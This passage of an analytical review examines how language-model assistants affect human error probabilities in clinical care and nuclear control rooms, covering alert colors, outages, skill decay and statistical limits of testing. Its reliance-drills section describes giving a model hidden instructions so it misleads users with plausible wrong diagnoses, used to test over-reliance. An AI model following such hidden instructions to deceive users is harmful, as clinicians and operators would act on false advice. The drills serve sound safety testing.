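Labeling a free-text answer with a color lets an analyst treat it much like an alarm. Korom and colleagues compared the final color for each part of a visit with the physicians' judgment of that part.

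| Final color | Diagnosis wrong | Treatment wrong | Investigations wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The color was informative for diagnosis and treatment, but not for investigations (the choice of tests). Physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the model marked treatment green, meaning it flagged no concerns. A clinician who is less vigilant after seeing green may make omission errors, which the trial's review of red alerts can't detect.

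In an earlier design, the screen stayed blank when the model found no problems, and clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. A green tick, added later, confirms that the check has finished, but not that the model had enough information to find a problem.

An alert's color and text come from the same model reading the same notes, so the color is not an independent check on the advice. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down, and a fluent explanation for such an alert would also have been wrong.

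It seems reasonable for an analyst to treat the color as affecting whether a clinician notices a problem and the text as affecting what they do about it. But neither study showed some clinicians the color without the text, so the size of each effect is unknown.

Version 1 of AI Consult had no colors and gave written advice only when a clinician pressed a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* audited that version and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to follow these recommendations fully or partly in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). When clinicians' own initial notes contained a risk, they reduced it in only about 22% of cases.

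Clinicians probably appeared to prefer bad advice because they could often "follow" it by doing nothing, while following good advice meant changing their plan. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, most involved the model endorsing, or failing to correct, something the clinician had already written. The 58% is therefore better evidence of false confirmation than of how often wrong advice changes a right decision.

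Version 2 introduced colors, automatic checks and compulsory pop-ups together, so a comparison of the versions can't show which change mattered.

### Nuclear plants and energy control rooms

A nuclear plant can use a language model to search documents, explain the condition of equipment, or advise a crew on operating the plant. A technician can often tell when a search has returned the wrong document, but wrong operating advice may lead directly to a human failure event. Evidence about search tools is therefore of little use in judging whether operating advice is safe.

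Idaho National Laboratory, working with the utility PSEG, demonstrated its VIPER system on the circulating water systems at two PSEG plant sites (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*). VIPER uses machine-learning models to diagnose faults such as a fouled waterbox, and language models to answer questions about the diagnosis, the data behind it and past work orders. It supports maintenance decisions, not the control-room crew's response to an accident.

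PSEG's monitoring and diagnostic center contributed to the work, and the researchers ran studies with experts from PSEG and elsewhere in the industry. They asked what information people would need to trust VIPER's recommendations, and changed the software in response to several of the answers. This is useful design research, but a person who has all the information they want can still accept a wrong diagnosis. Walker and colleagues recommend following users after adoption to see whether their confidence lasts.

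Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers to find out what might shape nuclear workers' trust in language models. They sorted the papers into four factors:

- Trustworthiness of the model, such as its truthfulness and robustness (21 papers).
- Performance, including how the system presents it to users (9 papers).
- Perceived risk (6 papers).
- Operator skill, in both the task and the use of AI (5 papers).

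The counts show which factors researchers have studied, not which matter most, and the papers concern automation and AI in general. The evidence on risk is the most relevant to HRA, but it is mixed. When the stakes were high, people relied on automation more in some studies and less in others. An analyst therefore can't assume that a crew will become more skeptical of an assistant during an emergency. Yamani and colleagues note that nobody has studied trust in language models under the risks specific to nuclear operation.

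They also suggest describing a model by a weighted sum of six attributes, including truthfulness, fairness and privacy. Future research would have to determine the weights. A sum seems wrong for safety-critical advice, because good privacy would make up for false statements.

*Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, draws on interviews with two energy-sector practitioners, in Denmark and Germany, and one AI security researcher. Its main findings are that operators' trust starts to form before deployment and that failed introductions are mostly problems of governance. It also argues that training operators won't help until the organization can absorb the new technology. The thesis acknowledges that three interviews can suggest these ideas but not establish them.

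*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 42 Penda staff about version 1 of the assistant. Staff described their trust as changing with use. Some had at first feared that the assistant would replace them, but became more confident after training and support from colleagues. For a human reliability analysis, this means that a trust rating made before installation may soon be out of date.

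### What field data miss

People tend to notice an assistant's successes. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If the assistant had wrongly reassured her, she might never have learned of the mistake and so could not have reported it.

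Incident reports have the same weakness. Staff filed only 12 patient safety reports during the 2025 study, although the physicians' ratings imply treatment errors in about half of all visits. None of the 12 involved advice that created a new risk, but in three the assistant failed to suggest a safer course, such as avoiding a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. If the clinicians took the lack of a warning as reassurance, these were omission errors.

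Patients' behavior doesn't reliably reveal errors either. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%). They may have been satisfied because they got a prescription.

User ratings are even less informative. Obong'o and colleagues report that clinicians rated 31% of version 1's answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The audit that found harmful advice in 7.8% of records covered the same version in some of the same months, but it examined only the longest type of answer, which made up 15% of uses. Its error rate may therefore not apply to the short summaries that clinicians preferred.

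Clinicians chose when to use Version 1, and did so in 56,050 of 258,106 visits. Some said they saved it for complex cases or used it to confirm a decision. Others didn't consult it because they were confident, though they could still have been wrong.

Comparing error rates with and without the assistant can be misleading if clinicians consult it more often on hard cases. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that clinicians working alone err in 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, and that the assistant cuts the error rate on hard cases to 15% without affecting easy ones. If they consult it in 50 of 800 easy cases and 150 of 200 hard ones, the error rate is 11.5% with the assistant and 2.2% without it. The assistant therefore appears to multiply errors by about five, even though it reduces them. Random assignment avoids this problem, which is a strong reason to prefer the two studies of version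 2.

Penda at least knew how many consultations took place. When a technician asks a public chatbot a question on a personal phone, the employer has no record of it, so an analyst may hear about a few errors without knowing whether they came from a hundred consultations or a hundred thousand.

### What a log would need to contain

The version 1 logs that Obong'o and colleagues analyzed listed the visit, clinic, date, type of prompt, number of uses and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. These data are enough to measure uptake, but not to estimate a human error probability (HEP). The table lists what an analyst would need for that estimate and how much of it Penda's later system provided.

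| Record | Why an analyst needs it | Version 2 at Penda |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, with or without a consultation | To know how many chances for error there were | Yes |
| Full input, full answer and model version | To find the rate of wrong advice for each type of question | Inputs and outputs |
| The user's decision before the advice | To separate changed minds from shared mistakes | Partly, from the notes at the time |
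| Whether the user saw the advice | To separate advice that users rejected from advice they never saw | Not in the early weeks |
| The final action and its timing | To find how often users follow advice, and whether they act in time | From the final notes |
| An independent verdict on both the advice and the action | To fill in the branches of the event tree | For samples |

An infant's death in the 2025 study shows why the fourth row matters. The assistant had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen for the infant's low oxygen saturation. Penda wasn't yet recording acknowledgments, and the pop-ups didn't always appear, so nobody knows whether the clinician ignored the alerts or never saw them.

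The reviewers should sample at random and include answers that nobody questioned and visits where the assistant raised no concern. The log should also include some advice that the software generated but didn't show, as in the Spanish trial with hidden suggestions and in Penda's logs for the comparison group.

Such a review would take a lot of work because wrong advice is rare. Measuring how often users follow wrong advice, to within 10 percentage points, takes roughly 100 cases of it. If 4.2% of answers are wrong, as with the red alerts in the trial, reviewers would have to check about 2,300 answers to find that many cases. A control room that consulted its assistant ten times a week would need more than four years to produce those answers, and nearly all of them would concern routine work.

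## Performance when the assistant is unavailable or degraded

An operator who has used an assistant for months may lose access to it in the middle of a task, or keep using it after its answers have become worse. An analyst who models only an assistant that works properly will miss both problems.

### Outages, delays, missing data and worse answers

| Condition | What the operator sees | Can the operator notice? | Likely effect |
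|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | An error message or no reply | Yes, at the next question | Slower or less accurate unaided work |
| Slow response | A wait of unknown length | Yes, but not how long it will last | Acting too late |
| Loss of plant data or documents | A fluent answer, perhaps without citations | Only if the software reports the loss, or the operator misses the citations | Following stale or fabricated details |
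| Quiet fall in answer quality | Normal-looking answers | Rarely | Following wrong advice more often |

A slow assistant can be worse than an unavailable one. Suppose a crew has 12 minutes for a task that takes 8 minutes without help. If the assistant is down, they can turn to the written procedure immediately and finish with 4 minutes to spare. If it is slow and they wait 5 minutes before giving up, they finish a minute too late. In IDHEAS-ECA, the delay raises Pt, the probability of acting too late. The risk would be lower if the software told the crew to continue without the assistant after a set time.

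When the link to plant data or procedures fails, a language model can still answer using its training and the operator's question, but any valve number in that answer may be made up. The software can detect a failed link, so it should display the failure and the time of the last reading it received.

The assistant's quality could fall without anyone noticing after the model is updated, or after procedures are revised and nobody loads the new version into the search system. Sánchez describes a sepsis-warning model that hospitals were already using when an outside evaluation found that it performed poorly. Clinicians can recognize a warning that plainly contradicts a patient's condition, but routine use had not revealed that the model's risk estimates were unreliable across patients as a group.

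A control-room crew would have the same difficulty. If the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 15% and the crew asks ten questions a week, the average number of wrong answers rises from 0.5 to 1.5 a week. Even a crew that recognized every error could easily attribute the increase to chance. If the plant's software tested the assistant every night on 200 questions with known answers, the number of wrong answers would rise from about 10 to about 30 a night, which is hard to miss.

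Whether people notice a fault also depends on whether it causes a false alarm or false reassurance. Bye (2020), in *Experiments performed in Halden simulators*, describes a test of a computerized procedure system that checks automatically whether the plant meets each step's condition. When researchers made this function fail, participants noticed a red cross for a condition that the plant met, but not a green checkmark for a condition that it did not meet. A red cross interrupts the procedure and gives people a reason to look, while a false checkmark lets them carry on. People would probably also fail to notice when an assistant wrongly reports that all is well.

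Those participants were not licensed operators. In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, as their plant's operating rules and training had taught them. Work practices can therefore expose a silent fault, though they add to the workload. Bye cites another study in which confirming the steps of computerized procedures gave the shift supervisor more work. The interface can also help. Research for the NRC on degraded digital control systems aimed to develop guidance for reviewing how well interfaces help operators detect degraded conditions.

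### Skill decay and the cost of interruption

An operator who loses an assistant may do worse than one who never had it, for two reasons. The operator's unaided skills may have decayed over months of disuse, and restoring them takes practice. The loss may also interrupt the task, so that the operator has to work out which readings the assistant had used and find the right place in the procedure. The operator may recover from the interruption within minutes, but an accident may require action sooner.

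The best-known evidence of skill decay comes from image-based AI that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, so it is only an analogy for free-text advice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it or left it off depending on the date. In colonoscopies without AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

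A before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The two centers with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Busier endoscopists may also have inspected the bowel more quickly, and Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study didn't report inspection times.

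Detection was also lower than expected with AI switched on. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. A randomized trial of the same device had found a relative gain of about 20%, so if only unaided skill had declined, the rate with AI should have been around 34%. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the endoscopists had become less attentive even when the AI was on. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall in unaided detection, but the patients may have differed in other ways.

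In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as skill reallocation, in which clinicians practice a task less once a tool does it reliably and focus on other tasks. In a published reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

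Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
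| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a fall as large as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69) is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The experienced group also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. For the inexperienced group, the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

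Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in the Polish study could be temporary, because the endoscopists were still using AI on other days. If so, that study is the better analogy for an outage at a plant that normally uses an assistant. The Norwegian trial is closer to a plant that has stopped using its assistant, so it is less reassuring about the first hours of an outage.

### Experiments that withdraw a language model

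*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments in which members of the public could use GPT-5 for a series of problems, then lost access without warning for the last three. The control groups worked alone throughout. The table gives the share of those last problems that people got wrong or skipped.

| Task | People analyzed | After withdrawal | Never assisted | Ratio |
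|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 43% | 26% | 1.7 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 29% | 23% | 1.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 24% | 11% | 2.2 |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with GPT-5 could meet this threshold by copying its answers. The second experiment avoided this problem by using an unaided pretest to select participants.

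A 15-minute session is too short for people to forget how to add fractions, so these results are better evidence of a short-term drop in performance than of skill decay. The control group had just practiced on their own, which may also explain part of the gap. In all three experiments, about half of the extra failures were skipped problems. Participants faced no penalty for wrong answers, and a crew in an emergency would be much less likely to give up.

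How people used GPT-5 also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for the control group. People chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect motivation. Bianchi, Zou and Zhou (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar pattern in two studies of problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 participants. People later did better on their own if the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had given them the next action. This is also a correlation, since people who were already struggling may have been more likely to need the next action.

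Other experiments found little or no harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who had learned with a language model scored 62% on an unaided test and those who had learned without one scored 65%, a difference that was not significant. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that some of the benefit lasted after the assistant was removed. But people in that study could reuse what they had learned, because the follow-up questions were about the task they had just completed with the assistant, and an operator who loses an assistant during a new fault cannot do the same.

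New operators may never acquire the skills that experienced operators could lose. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which about 1,000 high-school students practiced mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Operators who trained with an assistant from the beginning could therefore be more likely to make errors during an outage than veterans who have worked without one.

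None of these experiments involved a control-room crew losing access to a language model. The draft program for an October 2026 meeting, IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2026), lists a simulator study by Maren Eitrheim and colleagues on the loss of overview displays, but gives only its title. The study could help to estimate how much an interruption impairs performance in a control room. But a missing display is obvious, so the study wouldn't show whether crews notice when an assistant gets worse without any obvious sign.

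### Availability and the human error probability

Let A be the assistant's availability when the crew needs it, H_a the HEP with a working assistant, and H_w the HEP of a crew that has lost an assistant it normally uses. The overall HEP is:

HEP = A × H_a + (1 − A) × H_w

The human error probability (HEP) after the assistant is withdrawn, H_w, may be higher than the HEP of a crew that never had one, because of skill decay, interruption or both. As an invented example, the HEP might be 0.01 with the assistant, 0.02 for a crew that never had one, and 0.05 after withdrawal.

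| Availability | Calculation | Overall HEP |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.0104 |
| 75% | 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.05 | 0.03 |

At 99% availability, the assistant nearly halves the original unaided human error probability (HEP) of 0.02. Below 75%, the plant would be safer if it had never introduced the assistant. An analyst who used the original HEP for outages would calculate an overall HEP of 0.015 at 50% availability and wrongly conclude that the assistant still helped.

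The break-even point depends heavily on H_w, which nobody has measured for operators. In the invented example, the HEP after withdrawal is 2.5 times that of a crew that never had an assistant, a higher ratio than any Liu and colleagues found. With their lowest ratio, 1.3, H_w would be 0.026 and the break-even availability about 38%. Their participants were members of the public doing short exercises, so this calculation is only a sensitivity check.

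The formula has to use the assistant's availability during the accident, which can be far below its yearly average. A ten-hour accident takes up about 0.1% of a year, so an assistant could fail in every such accident and still be available 99.9% of the year.

An accident and the loss of the assistant may have the same cause. A loss of outside power can start an accident and shut down the network that connects the control room to a hosted model. A fire can damage the cables that carry plant data, and a cyberattack can affect both the plant and the assistant. During a major event, many people at the site may also send questions at once and slow the responses. If half of the accidents in a risk model begin with a power loss that disables the assistant, its average availability across those accidents can't exceed 50%, even if the supplier has recorded higher availability overall.

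Setting the availability separately for each kind of accident is better than using this average. In the example, the HEP would be about 0.01 for accidents that leave the assistant running and 0.05 for those that disable it. The average of 0.03 would understate the risk in a power loss, when the crew may have the least other help.

The formula also treats the assistant as either working or absent, which leaves out a quiet fall in quality. Suppose that it works properly 97% of the time, is unavailable 1% of the time, and gives seriously degraded answers in the remaining 2%, when the HEP is 0.15 because the crew still trusts it:

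0.97 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.0132

The degraded answers contribute 0.003, six times as much as the outages. A supplier's availability figure would probably count those hours as normal service.

### Practice without the assistant

Regular practice without the assistant is the obvious protection against skill decay. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with AI switched off, in routine work or simulation, and auditing performance separately with and without it. A position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, also recommends "AI-off" practice, and Stein proposes periodic manual exercises for people who review nuclear safety documents. These proposals are sensible, but none of the three sources includes a trial showing how much practice is enough.

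In the Polish study, 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, or 47%, took place without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, doing nearly half the work unaided didn't prevent it. Simply switching the assistant off may therefore be less useful than practice with feedback on what the person missed.

Practice should match the kind of loss expected. A simulator session that starts without the assistant exercises unaided diagnosis but doesn't prepare a crew to lose the assistant halfway through. Instructors could run both kinds of session, and could also slow the assistant's responses or cut its link to plant data. Comparing crews that lose the assistant at the start with crews that lose it midway would help to separate skill decay from the effect of the interruption. Estimating the full withdrawal penalty would require a comparison group that had never used an assistant, which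 may become hard to find once most plants have one.

The assistant's design could also help. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, feedback that encouraged people to reflect on their own thinking made them hand fewer problems to the language model and improved their later unaided scores. A reward for effort had no significant effect on either. During routine work, a plant's assistant could explain the plant's state and ask the operator for a diagnosis before recommending an action, but asking could waste time in an emergency.

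### Reliance drills

Practice without the assistant does not test whether operators notice when its advice gets worse. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes an exercise in which an investigator deliberately puts mistakes into an assistant's advice and observes whether the user rejects them. The investigator can edit the answers by hand or give the model hidden instructions to mislead the user. In the paper's example, hidden instructions led GPT-4o mini to attribute a heart sound to the wrong disorder and give a plausible explanation, although it usually answered the question correctly.

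Hunter and colleagues compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. The investigator chooses mistakes that are serious but not too obvious, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm, and arranges a warning or further training for anyone who relied too much on the advice. An unannounced drill during normal work is more realistic, but a false recommendation to close a valve could cause the kind of accident the drill is meant to prevent. Hunter and colleagues conclude that some settings, such as nuclear command and control, are always too dangerous for unannounced drills during normal work, and that drills there belong in a training environment. The same restriction makes sense for reactor control rooms and cockpits.

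The proposal includes no trial data, but the idea has some support. Stein reports that in aviation, training with deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias more than warnings alone, though it doesn't eliminate the bias.

Drills also help human reliability analysis because they supply wrong advice, which appears too rarely in ordinary logs for investigators to measure how people respond to it. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the user would solve better alone, so investigators need to estimate the user's unaided performance. They would also need to include correct advice in the drills and record the operator's first answer to measure both reliance rates. Natural errors saved from earlier tests would be better material than planted ones.

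A single drill is weak evidence about an individual operator. Someone who resists wrong advice 60% of the time will pass most drills, and someone who resists it 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten drills. Pooled results from many crews are much more informative, and they are what an analyst needs for an event tree.

Hunter and colleagues warn that frequent drills could make people anxious or too suspicious of good advice, and recommend a debriefing after each drill. Some people may also switch to unmonitored AI systems to avoid the drills.

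## Whether a numerical error probability is meaningful for open-ended advice

Analysts could use drills and simulator sessions to replace the invented rates in an event tree with measured ones. It would still be unclear what the resulting probability referred to, because an assistant that answers any question has no fixed task on which its failures could be counted.

### Objections to a single number

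A human error probability (HEP) is a rate of failure per demand, so an analyst has to know what counts as a demand. For a feedwater pump, a demand is a signal to start. For an assistant, it is a question, but operators decide what to ask, and nobody can list their questions in advance. In the power-grid test described earlier, GPT-5.4's error rate ranged from 12.5% to 40% depending on the type of question, so its rate in a control room would vary with the types of question controllers asked.

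In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes a stronger version of this objection about tests designed to provoke harmful output. If a model fails on only one kind of question, and that kind is rare in the test but common in use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur found that the prompts in two public test sets were about three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 ordinary user queries. Those tests imitate attackers, so some of the gap is intentional. But questions that engineers write for an acceptance test could differ just as much from what an operator types during an accident.

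A second problem is that correctness comes in degrees. In the NHS medication reviews, the rate of wrong advice was 53% or about 5%, depending on how serious an error had to be to count.

The operator's wording affects the advice. A crew under stress may be more likely to put a mistaken diagnosis into the question, and the assistant may then agree with it. The conditions that make the operator unreliable can thus make the assistant unreliable too, so an analyst can't measure their error probabilities separately and multiply them.

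The Nuclear AI Wiki reports that no empirical data from evaluations of AI in nuclear work existed as of April 2026. According to a document from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), AI applications generally lack a specification of their expected behavior, which makes hazard analysis very difficult and limits what testing can achieve.

### The case for using one anyway

Human reliability analysis (HRA) has never had much data. A working group of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency named the scarcity of human performance data as a significant challenge in 2004, according to a 2015 report by the agency. Kim (2020), in *Considerations for generating meaningful HRA data*, writes that the data in practical use came largely from expert judgment or quite old sources. Skogstad and colleagues point out that analysts still use numbers from THERP, a method published in 1983 for the control rooms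 of that time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission searched the literature for measurements of human error and generalized them to nuclear tasks for its own database, IDHEAS-DATA.

A human error probability (HEP) often rests partly on expert judgment, so it can be estimated without direct data. But the experts behind existing estimates had usually watched many crews work with alarms and procedures. Hardly anyone has watched licensed crews respond to wrong advice from a language model, so estimates for that situation would rest on much less experience.

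The objection about demands is weaker when the task is narrow and the assistant doesn't change. An analyst could define the task as finding the steps for lining up auxiliary feedwater after a loss of main feedwater, using one version of the assistant with one set of documents. Each loss of main feedwater is then a demand. The analyst could collect the questions that crews ask the assistant in a simulator and weight each wording by how often crews use it.

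Even when advice can be partly correct, an analyst could estimate the human error probability (HEP) without grading any answers. A human failure event depends on what happens to the plant, so the analyst could count how often crews with the assistant fail. Grading would be necessary only to explain the failures or to apply the result to another assistant.

The last argument for a number is that a risk model needs one. An analyst who refuses to choose a value will probably leave the old human error probability in place, which amounts to assuming that the assistant has no effect. This is a good reason to make the assumption explicit, but it isn't evidence that any particular number is correct.

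On balance, a human error probability (HEP) is meaningful for a crew doing a narrow task with a fixed assistant. It loses that meaning in open conversation during an unusual accident, where nobody knows what the crew will ask and the tests may all miss the assistant's worst errors. A single HEP for "using the assistant" therefore has no clear meaning.

### Three thousand trials

Even for a narrow task, showing that an HEP is low takes a great deal of data. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

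(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. With no failures in 30 trials, the HEP could still be as high as about 10%. To show that it is below 0.001, an analyst needs about 3,000 trials without a failure (Kaur gives 2,995). One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials.

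A good crew could easily fail this test. If its true HEP were 0.0005, half the target, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

The event tree reduces the work because its branches need different kinds of trial. Suppose simulator studies show that operators follow at most half of the wrong answers to a certain question. If the assistant is wrong less than 0.2% of the time, the wrong-advice branch contributes less than 0.001 to the error probability. Analysts can check the assistant's error rate without crews, by having reviewers confirm that 1,500 of its answers contain no errors. They still need an operator error rate for the right-advice branch, but may be able to adapt one from existing HRA data.

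### Trials that share crews or questions

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent. If one crew makes 50 decisions, they share the same training, habits and trust in the assistant, so they provide less information than single decisions by 50 crews. The usual correction is the design effect, where m is the number of decisions per crew and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same crew:

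design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent decisions. The table applies this to 3,000 decisions with no failures.

| Crews × decisions each | Correlation | Equivalent independent decisions | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 × 10 | 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.2% |
| 60 × 50 | 0.1 | 508 | 0.6% |
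| 60 × 50 | 1 | 60 | 5% |

In the last row, each crew always behaves the same way. As *Adding Error Bars to Evals* explains, a perfectly correlated group counts as a single observation.

Kaur warns that putting the corrected number into the 3/n rule gives only a rough approximation, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) supports this recommendation. In its simulations of small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. If there are no failures, though, the data contain no information about the correlation, so an analyst has to assume a value or take one from another study.

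Shared questions cause the same problem. If 3,000 crews all see the same ten answers, the study measures responses to those answers very precisely but has a sample of only ten for claims about the assistant's advice in general. The variance formula for repeated runs implies the same limit.

An analyst also has to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur describes a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude 2 model 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response judged harmful. This gives a rate of about 1.2% per prompt, but it doesn't give the rate per response, which is the one that matters to a user. Kaur also argues that when an expert sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, the whole series is one trial. Ten follow-up questions that a crew asks an assistant about one fault are likewise one trial.

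Published experiments are far too small to support a human error probability (HEP) of 0.001. In the dermatology study, physicians were initially right and the assistant wrong in only 48 decisions, and the physicians deferred to the assistant in 17 of them. If those decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 49%. Because the rate is high, even this small sample gives a useful first estimate of how often professionals follow wrong advice. However, the study tested physicians rather than reactor operators.

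### Five ways to represent the assistant

| Option | Decision it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | Comparing total risk, for a narrow task with good simulator data | Hides doubtful assumptions |
| Range | Whether to use the assistant, if the whole range falls on one side of the unaided HEP | Often falls on both sides |
| Pessimistic screening value | Accepting an assistant that passes, or choosing events for closer study | A failed screening reveals little |
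| Ranking of scenarios without numbers | Where to test first or restrict use | Can't show that total risk is acceptable |
| No credit for the assistant | A safety case that relies on other systems | Wrong advice can still do harm |

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, gives a doubtful point estimate. In the paper, a laboratory worker misses 20% of hazards and an AI system misses 40%. Radpour multiplies the two rates and concludes that together they miss 8%. This assumes their errors are independent, but Radpour also accepts that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI uncritically.

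The same figures are compatible with very different results. If the worker keeps looking as carefully as before and acts on every correct warning, the pair could miss from 0% to 20% of hazards, depending on how often both miss the same ones. If the worker stops looking and relies entirely on the AI, they miss 40%. If the worker does this in half of cases and the errors are independent in the rest, the pair misses 24%, which is worse than the 20% the worker misses alone. Under the same assumptions, the pair does worse than the worker alone once the worker relies entirely on the AI in more than 37.5% of cases.

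A range makes such assumptions visible. Suppose, with invented limits, that an assistant gives wrong advice 2% to 15% of the time, operators follow 20% to 60% of that wrong advice, and they err 0.5% of the time when the advice is right. The event-tree formula then gives an HEP between 0.009 and 0.094. If the unaided HEP is 0.2, the assistant lowers it across the whole range, and if it is 0.005, the assistant raises it. If it is 0.05, the analyst can't tell whether the assistant helps, which is a good reason to pay for a simulator study.

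The Nuclear AI Wiki recommends pessimistic values, which seem cautious, but it isn't obvious which values are pessimistic, because following advice helps when the advice is right. An analyst who assumes the worst for both good and bad advice is describing an odd, though possible, crew that rejects much of the good advice and accepts most of the bad.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object more generally that using a 95% upper bound to be conservative can backfire when the value goes into a later calculation or decision. For example, comparing a pessimistic HEP for crews with an assistant against a realistic one for crews without it could lead a plant to reject an assistant that reduces risk. Winkler et al. recommend instead combining what analysts already know with the data and keeping the full spread of uncertainty.

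That advice is sound, but it requires prior knowledge. Without it, the estimate can depend heavily on which neutral starting assumption, or prior, the analyst chooses. After 30 trials with no failures, a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely beforehand, gives an average HEP of 3.1%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.6%.

An analyst could rank scenarios without calculating error probabilities, placing highest those where wrong advice would look plausible, the action would be hard to reverse, and nothing else would reveal the error in time. This ranking is enough to decide which scenarios to simulate first, and perhaps where to switch the assistant off, but a manager needs numerical estimates to know whether the plant still meets its risk target.

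An analyst who gives the assistant no credit uses the human error probability (HEP) for an unaided crew and ignores any benefit from the assistant. Leaving a spare pump out of a risk model is usually cautious, because at worst the pump does nothing. But an assistant's wrong advice can lead a crew to abandon a correct diagnosis, so the true HEP may be higher than the unaided one. Giving no credit is therefore cautious only if something else limits the damage, such as the conventional backup systems that Bye proposes. A plant could also keep the assistant out of accident response, provided that crews don't consult one on their phones.

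### Simulated crews

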